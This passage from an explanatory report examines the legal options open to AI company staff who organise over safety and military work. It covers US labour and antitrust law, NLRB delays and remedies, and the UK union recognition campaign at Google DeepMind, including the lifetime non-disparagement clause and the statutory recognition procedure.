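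xAI's staff may have a problem of their own. The company is now part of SpaceX, and in February 2026 the Board dropped a case against SpaceX on the view that it fell under the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railways and airlines.

These exclusions weaken Alexander's argument from scarcity. The researchers who are hardest to replace often run teams, so they have less legal protection than junior engineers. A group that included both would have leverage and legal rights, but its most valuable members would have only the leverage to protect them.

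### Sorting the demands

The table applies these rules to five demands that AI staff might make. It assumes that nobody involved is a supervisor or managerial employee and that nobody reveals trade secrets.

| Demand | Connection with working conditions | Joint letter or petition | Complete walkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against retaliation for reporting concerns | Direct, since they govern discipline and dismissal | Very likely protected | Very likely protected |
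| More staff for the safety team | Strong if workloads are part of the complaint | Likely protected | Likely protected |
| Job security as AI automates research | Direct | Very likely protected | Very likely protected |
| No work on a less monitorable model | Weak, unless the design changes the staff's own jobs | Uncertain | Doubtful, and refusing only this task is unprotected |
| A general pause in AI development | Very weak, unless tied to job losses | Doubtful | Probably unprotected |

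Staff at Meta have already made a demand much like the third. In May 2026 they posted flyers in at least five US offices against a programme that records employees' computer use to train AI models. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against the programme. Surveillance at work and the fear of training one's own replacement are clear examples of working conditions.

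Alexander recommends starting with job losses from automated research, partly because this might attract colleagues who do not worry about extinction. This is also good legal advice. Automated research is connected to AI safety, so staff would not have to invent a grievance. But a company could meet the demand with generous severance pay and keep automating at the same speed.

Staff who leave work to demand a general pause from the government also risk discipline. In a 2008 memo, the Board's general counsel advised that employers may apply ordinary attendance rules to employees who leave work for political advocacy, even if the cause affects their jobs. Staff would be much safer signing a letter outside working hours.

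Alexander points out that staff can still strike without legal protection. An unprotected strike is not a crime, but the company may dismiss everyone who takes part. He thinks it would not dare to do so. He might be right about a strike by the forty people who know how to train the next model, but they could not be sure before striking.

### Replacing strikers

An employer cannot dismiss workers for a protected strike, but it can hire replacements, who may be permanent under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). If the strike is a response to the employer's breach of the NLRA, such as an unlawful dismissal, strikers can return to their jobs when it ends, even if this displaces their replacements.

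Replaced strikers remain employees, so Alexander is slightly wrong to write that a company could replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs were taken. Once they offer unconditionally to return, the company must normally recall them as suitable positions open, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere. At a fast-growing company, they could be recalled within weeks.

AI systems complicate this protection. A company may keep operating during a strike, and the NLRA does not prohibit it from giving some of the strikers' work to AI agents. If the company then abolishes the positions for genuine business reasons, the strikers have no vacancy to return to.

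### Agreements between staff at rival companies

OpenAI and Anthropic would take a legal risk by agreeing not to build a type of model, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Workers have an exemption, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court held that it applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups.

The second condition is harder to meet. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court ruled that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose terms on their competitors. Suppose OpenAI's staff decide to refuse to work on a dangerous design and Anthropic's staff promise them to do the same, with neither employer involved. They have a reasonable claim to the exemption, at least if the design affects their jobs. But if Sam Altman privately encouraged his staff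 to call their friends at Anthropic because he could not lawfully call Dario Amodei himself, the staff would be carrying messages between competitors and would probably lose the exemption.

Alexander concedes that a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two executives would be harder to defend. But one of his main arguments for organising at a well-run company is that staff could make deals when "executives' hands are tied". The arrangement's antitrust exemption becomes weaker the more closely it serves that purpose. He also expects any sanctions to be weak, which is optimistic because private antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses and deliberate agreements between competitors can be crimes.

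The law also limits which company staff may strike against. Anthropic employees may put pressure on Anthropic, but a labour organisation at OpenAI that called a strike to make OpenAI stop dealing with Anthropic could break the NLRA's ban on secondary boycotts. Two Supreme Court cases from 1982 concerned dockworkers who refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. ILA*, the Court held that the dockworkers' political motive alone did not allow a federal judge to order them back to work. In *ILA v. Allied International*, it held that the boycott was still illegal and that an importer could sue.

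The least risky way for staff at the two companies to cooperate is probably for each group to publish its demands to its own employer. Each group would then know the other's demands without having promised the other anything.

### How long a Board case takes

An employee cannot sue under these provisions. She must instead file a charge with the Board within six months, so a charge over a dismissal on 1 October 2026 would be due around the start of April 2027. A regional office usually takes 7 to 14 weeks to decide whether the charge has merit. If the office finds merit and the company will not settle, the case goes to an administrative judge, then to the Board in Washington and often to a federal appeals court. Contested cases often take several years. If the Board's general counsel, a presidential appointee, declines to proceed, the employee generally cannot appeal further.

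SpaceX dismissed several employees in June 2022 after they organised an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. National Labor Relations Board officials issued a complaint in January 2024, and SpaceX immediately sued to have the Board's structure declared unconstitutional. An appeals court kept the Board's case on hold in August 2025. The Board dropped the case in February 2026 without ruling on whether the dismissals were lawful.

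The Board needs three members to decide cases and lacked them for most of 2025, after President Trump dismissed one. The Senate restored the quorum that December by confirming two Republicans. The only Democrat's term was due to end on 27 August 2026, which would leave two members unless the Senate filled another seat. Regional offices can still investigate without a quorum, but the Board cannot decide appeals. The blog OnLabor noted on 30 June 2026 that the Supreme Court had ended removal protections for agencies. A president can therefore probably dismiss Board members whose decisions he dislikes.

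By custom, the Board overturns its precedents only with three votes, so two Republican members could not overturn rulings such as *McLaren Macomb* by themselves, though a third might make it possible. California passed a law letting its own labour board take cases the federal Board could not handle, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025.

The remedies are modest as well. The Board can order reinstatement and back pay, minus what the person earned in the meantime, but it cannot fine a company. Take an engineer on the $557,000 that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic. If a rival hires her on the same pay after two months, her back pay is:

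- $557,000 × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ $93,000

Researchers with scarce skills have the most leverage, but they can recover the least back pay because they find new jobs quickly. Since 2022 the Board has also awarded compensation for other foreseeable financial losses, which might include forfeited equity, but appeals courts disagree about whether the Board has the power to award it.

The National Labor Relations Board's lawyers can ask a federal court to reinstate a fired worker temporarily while the case continues. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made this harder to get. California's SB 53 is much better for the employees it covers, because they can ask a court for an injunction themselves.

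Alexander treats the delay as a reason to test the limits of the law, because advanced AI may arrive before a court rules. This works for a group that is still employed and wants publicity, but the delay mostly helps the company when it has already dismissed the worker.

### The case against organising

Some staff would see a union as an insult to managers they trust. AI developers also depend on informal discussion between researchers and executives, and executives might speak less freely if every conversation could become evidence in a labour dispute. Alexander replies that a staff group can make a trusted company's promises more credible. This would work best if the group asked for things the company had already promised, such as outside evaluators by a certain date, and staff would have a reason to organise if the company resented even that request.

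A more serious worry is that the group would end up pursuing goals other than safety. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 American tech workers who organise colleagues, describes an industry of mass layoffs and algorithmic surveillance. Many employees would reasonably care more about these than about whether a model's reasoning is readable. They might also oppose safety measures that delayed a share sale. The law encourages a focus on pay and jobs, because it protects demands about them far better than demands made on the public's behalf.

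An informal group can limit this by stating its purpose and admitting only people who share it. A recognised union could not, since it would have to represent everyone in its bargaining unit. Recognition would bring a right to bargain, but Alexander thinks it would also restrict a union's advocacy on wider causes. He overstates the restriction, because a recognised union may campaign on such causes, though it cannot insist on them in bargaining or strike to force them into a contract. Few AI staff are likely to face this choice soon, since only 1.3% of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union, according to Andrias.

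The most serious objection is that organised staff would slow down the careful companies and let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic had the highest share of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and xAI had no comparable group of signers, so a strike for a pause would probably begin at a company whose managers already agreed with much of it. Alexander makes the same argument against unilateral stopping, and it also applies to his proposal.

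Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a less damaging pause in which a company would stop its capability work, move the people doing it to safety research and products, and resume training if no rival followed. Staff could demand this from their employer. Irving warns that the condition is harder to apply than it sounds, because executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals had slowed down. A staff group would face the same difficulty in deciding when to return to work.

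The objection has little force against the demands that the law protects best. Rules against retaliation would not delay a model, and a company might spend more on a larger safety team but need not lose its lead. Staff could win these demands first and learn how many colleagues would support harder ones. If Alexander is right that AI may start to make researchers obsolete in 2027, staff have little time to learn this.

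## The union campaign at Google DeepMind in London

Alexander advised American researchers not to wait for a recognised union, but staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to get one. An employer that recognises a union agrees to negotiate with it as the representative of a group of workers. If the employer refuses, a British union can seek statutory recognition from the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require the employer to bargain. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite applied to the committee on 12 November 2026. The staff behind the application hope to be the first at a leading AI developer to unionise, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

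### From protests to a union

The campaign grew out of objections to military work. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. In April 2024, staff in New York and California held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 28 people that week, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, and said they had disrupted its offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. The protesters' group put the eventual total at about 50. A month after the sit-ins, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed an internal letter against military contracts, according to TIME.

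Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped the 2018 promise in February 2025. The union drive dates from that decision, according to WIRED reporting summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By April 2025, about 300 London staff were seeking to join the CWU, the Financial Times reported.

The same two unions were already campaigning across all of Google UK, mostly over ordinary workplace grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites the mass layoffs of 2023, pay and disciplinary procedures. By November 2025 the unions had made an earlier application to the Committee over Google UK Limited. That application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google said it had no recognised union in the UK.

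In February 2026 Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on routing electricity through power grids, helped organise a demonstration outside the London office. One banner read "No AI in the kill chain". In April Google signed a contract letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. It permits "any lawful government purpose" but restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Liguori stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign.

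### Six months of talks

In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only existing members voted, and Google pointed out to Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. The unions wrote to the company, which had ten working days to respond. In a letter of 19 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to meet them through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

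Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement. Without an extension, the window would have closed around mid-June, but the unions did not apply to the Committee until November.

The union and Google DeepMind disagree about how the talks went. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to HR staff, who treated it as a formality. Google DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had listened to staff on both sides and "acted in good faith from the outset", and that it respected employees' right to decide whether to join a union. Nobody has published a record of the meetings, so outsiders can't tell whose account is fairer.

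Google also defends the military contracts, saying it reviews them against its AI principles. In April a spokeswoman said the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI and cloud companies.

### Liguori's resignation and the lifetime clause

Liguori's last day at DeepMind was 20 October 2026. She had helped with the union effort for about a year but decided that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said. She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Google responded that it had dedicated channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

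She also revealed that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, published the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said he had raised it in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September and nothing had changed. Such a clause cannot stop a protected disclosure in the UK. But an opinion such as "Google should not sell AI to armies" probably doesn't qualify as a protected disclosure, so the clause could still deter people from expressing it.

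After the clause became public, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November, Google said it had removed the lifetime restriction for new hires. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that existing contracts were unchanged and that new hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. By 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google was looking to amend the older contracts too.

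This resembles OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements in 2024. At DeepMind, two people who had resigned did more to change the clause in two weeks than an internal complaint had done in a month. The union drive may have made Google more willing to change the clause, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### How statutory recognition works

The procedure changed in April 2026, when parts of the Employment Rights Act 2025 took effect. It now has six steps:

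1. **Request.** The unions ask the employer in writing to recognise them. If it refuses or the talks fail, they can apply to the Committee.
2. **Acceptance.** The Committee checks that the application is valid. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and no other union may already have recognition for any of the workers concerned. The long-standing rule is that at least 10% of them must be union members, though the new Act lets ministers reduce this to as little as 2%.
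3. **Bargaining unit.** This is the group of workers the union would represent. If the two sides cannot agree on it, the Committee decides, starting from the unions' proposal. It mainly asks whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
4. **Evidence of support.** If most workers in the unit are union members, the Committee can normally grant recognition without a ballot. It can still order one in some cases, for example if it thinks a vote would be good for industrial relations.
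5. **Ballot.** If most are not members, an independent person runs a secret ballot of everyone in the unit, including people who have not joined a union.
6. **Bargaining method.** If the unions win, they and the employer have 30 working days to agree how they will negotiate. If they can't, the Committee can impose a method.

The 2025 Act helps unions most at the second and fifth steps. Unions used to have to show, usually with a petition, that most workers would probably support recognition. They then had to win a majority of the votes cast and the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), unions no longer have to show likely support or meet the 40% threshold, and a simple majority of votes cast is enough.

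The old rule required at least 40% of the unit to vote in favour, while the new rule requires only a majority of those who vote. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn they hoped that more than half of 1,200 staff would vote and that most of those would vote yes. The smallest result that meets this hope, 301 votes in favour from 601 voters, would win under the new rule, but the old rule would have required 480.

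A low-turnout victory would oblige Google to bargain but would give the unions little leverage, because Google could reasonably doubt that 151 supporters out of 1,000 could organise an effective strike.

### Has the Committee ordered a ballot?

There was no official record of a ballot order by early December 2026. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming union election", but the organisers had told colleagues only that they expected a ballot in the coming months. A union uses the standard application form to ask the Committee to decide whether the proposed bargaining unit is appropriate and whether most of its workers support the union. Filing the form does not set a date for a vote, and there may be no vote if most of the workers are union members.

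Two other applications under the new rules show why a ballot order by 1 December was unlikely. The Committee took 20 days to decide whether to accept a rail union's application over Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire Traction Company, and 64 days to decide on the same union's application over Victa Railfreight. Counting from 12 November, those intervals give:

- 20 days: 2 December 2026
- 64 days: 15 January 2027

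These dates cover only the acceptance decision. A dispute over the bargaining unit would add several weeks. The CWU's technology branch recently had such a dispute over the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff, because the two sides disagreed about the representation of managers. The Committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A whole case can take much longer and still fail. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, under the old rules, and the Committee rejected its claim in June 2026.

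Reports also differ on how many DeepMind staff could vote. Most give about 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 and describes this as the whole London office. WIRED specified about 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", so the lower figure may leave out some research staff, but neither report explains the difference. The final number will be the size of the bargaining unit that the parties agree or the Committee sets. These staff can already join a union, so WIRED was slightly wrong to say they would "qualify for union membership" if the bid succeeded. Recognition would let the unions bargain for all of them, members or not.

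### Protection for the organisers

British law protects people who campaign for union recognition, however few colleagues have joined them. A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason is that the employee supported recognition, tried to persuade colleagues or voted in the ballot. As with whistleblowing, the employee needs no minimum length of service and has seven days after dismissal to seek interim relief. The law also forbids lesser punishments for the same reasons, such as denying a promotion.

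The protection does not cover unreasonable conduct. An engineer who campaigned at lunchtime would be protected, but one who claimed sick leave as a protest might not be. Google could also give a different reason for a dismissal, and a tribunal would then have to decide whether that reason was a pretext.

The procedure also reduces the first-mover problem because most supporters never have to identify themselves to the employer. During the earlier Google UK campaign, Unite promised in its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* that only the Committee or Acas would see the signatures, to verify the level of support. When the Committee checks membership, it normally compares the union's list with the employer's and reports only the totals. The organisers of the conditional pledge wanted a trusted third party to do this kind of confidential check. Here a public body does it,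 and the result can bind the company.

The DeepMind campaign still needs organisers, who are easier to identify than other supporters. They have tried to avoid having leaders whom the company could single out, and told Steinhorn that Serbia's "faceless" student movement partly inspired them. They speak to reporters anonymously. Liguori spoke to the press under her own name as she was leaving.

### What Google would have to bargain over

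The staff's main demands are:

- an end to the use of Google AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds

None of these falls under statutory recognition, which covers pay, hours and holidays. The unions' request for recognition named only those three subjects, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. DeepMind has reportedly argued that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts they work on. It is right that the law cannot compel Google to bargain over this, but Google could agree to discuss any subject.

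Recognition gives an employer some duties beyond bargaining. The employer must disclose information the union needs for bargaining, and the Committee can order it to do so, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The employer must also consult the union on collective redundancies, on transfers of staff to another business and, if the union asks, on health and safety. The table applies these rules to the campaign's demands and to others that safety researchers might add.

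| Subject | Google's duty after recognition |
|---|---|
| Pay, including bonus rules; hours; holidays | Bargain |
| Collective redundancies, for example if AI takes over research work | Consult |
| Staff's own health and safety | Consult, if the union asks |
| A right to refuse projects on ethical grounds | None |
| Ending military contracts or restoring the 2018 promise | None |
| An independent ethics body | None |
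| Removing the lifetime clause from existing contracts | None |
| Minimum safety tests before a release | None |

Even where Google must bargain, it does not have to agree. Staff would need Google's consent for anything in the last five rows, and they might win it through publicity, the threat of resignations or industrial action.

A union can call industrial action without being recognised by the employer, but it must first hold a separate ballot of its members and give notice. British law can then protect staff who refuse only some of their duties, which American law generally does not. This protection could cover the "research strikes" that Computer Weekly says DeepMind staff are considering, in which they would refuse to do work expected to improve products such as Gemini. The company could still withhold pay from staff who did only part of their job.

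The action must also be mainly about a trade dispute, such as one over terms of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union planned to stop the FA Cup final from reaching viewers in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting members refuse such broadcasts, and the BBC had refused. But in *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute simply by demanding a new contract term.

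A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract would therefore be legally risky. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would be less risky, because that right concerns what employees must do at work. The right to refuse is the only one of the four demands that the law could help staff win, although Google has no duty to bargain over it.

### The agreement with Prospect

On 2 November, ten days before the DeepMind application, another union, Prospect, announced an agreement with Google. The agreement lets Prospect speak to Google employees in the UK about joining a union (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). It covers about 7,000 staff but not DeepMind.

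Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* notes that the announcement came days after a new right of access took effect. The Employment Rights Act lets independent unions seek access to a workplace without first applying for recognition, and the Committee can settle disputes about access. Prospect might therefore soon have obtained what Google gave it even without the deal.

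Access gives Prospect much less than recognition would. It can recruit members and hear their concerns, but Google need not bargain with it. If it recruits enough people, it could later seek recognition through the same six steps. The DeepMind unions are further ahead because they already have members and an application, but they will also need access to the rest of the staff before any ballot. If the two sides cannot agree on the terms of access, the Committee has ten working days to set them, according to *Trade unions*, a summary of the new rules by the law firm Hill Dickinson. A union can also complain of unfair practices up to five working days after the ballot closes, and no longer has to prove that they affected anyone's vote.

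The agreement with Prospect should not block the DeepMind application, because it gives the union access rather than recognition. If Google had recognised Prospect for DeepMind staff, the Committee might have had to reject the application. Employers have sometimes recognised a union they prefer to keep another out, but there is no sign that Google has tried this at DeepMind.

### Could the union serve other safety concerns?

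Suppose that Google recognises the unions, and that the safety tester from the earlier examples, whose managers skipped a biological weapons test, works at DeepMind in London. The unions could not make Google bargain about the test. Health and safety consultation would not cover it either, because it concerns danger to staff, not to the public. The duty to disclose information covers only what a union needs for bargaining, so Google would not have to hand over the test records.

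The tester would also have to be careful about what she told the unions. UK whistleblowing law would readily protect her if she sought advice from a lawyer the union provided, but less readily if she took her concerns to an ordinary union official, because the official is an outsider with no power over AI safety. If Google disciplined her, she could bring a union representative to the hearing, but workers have that right even where the employer recognises no union.

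Recognition would be more useful before anything went wrong. If DeepMind paid a team a bonus for launching a model by a certain date, the unions could ask it to still pay the bonus if the team delayed the launch to finish a test. This would be a safety measure, but it is plainly about pay, so Google would have to negotiate. The unions could also bargain over the hours of a testing team that was too small for its work.

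A right to refuse projects could serve both causes if its wording were broad enough. The organisers told Steinhorn that they were mainly thinking of technology for automated killing and surveillance. A clause covering any serious ethical objection might also help a researcher who objected to building a model that hides more of its reasoning, but one limited to military work would not. Google would be less likely to agree to the broad version, because it could affect almost any project. An individual right of refusal would not stop the work if colleagues were willing to take it over, perhaps at Google's offices in California, where a British bargaining unit has no force.

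The campaign's supporters may not want to use much of their influence on catastrophic risks. Liguori said that attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. One of Steinhorn's sources thought Americans were more worried about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts. DeepMind staff also disagree about military work, and Liguori acknowledged that many accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. Staff who disagree about the Pentagon might still agree to remove the lifetime clause, because it restricts criticism of an unsafe model as much as criticism of a weapons contract.

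The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will use the same procedure. Those staff would not have to share the DeepMind campaign's concerns, since the Committee does not ask why people want a union. Safety researchers at any company would need to check whether the bargaining unit includes them. If DeepMind's unit turns out to cover only product-focused roles, it could exclude some of the researchers who test its models for catastrophic risks.
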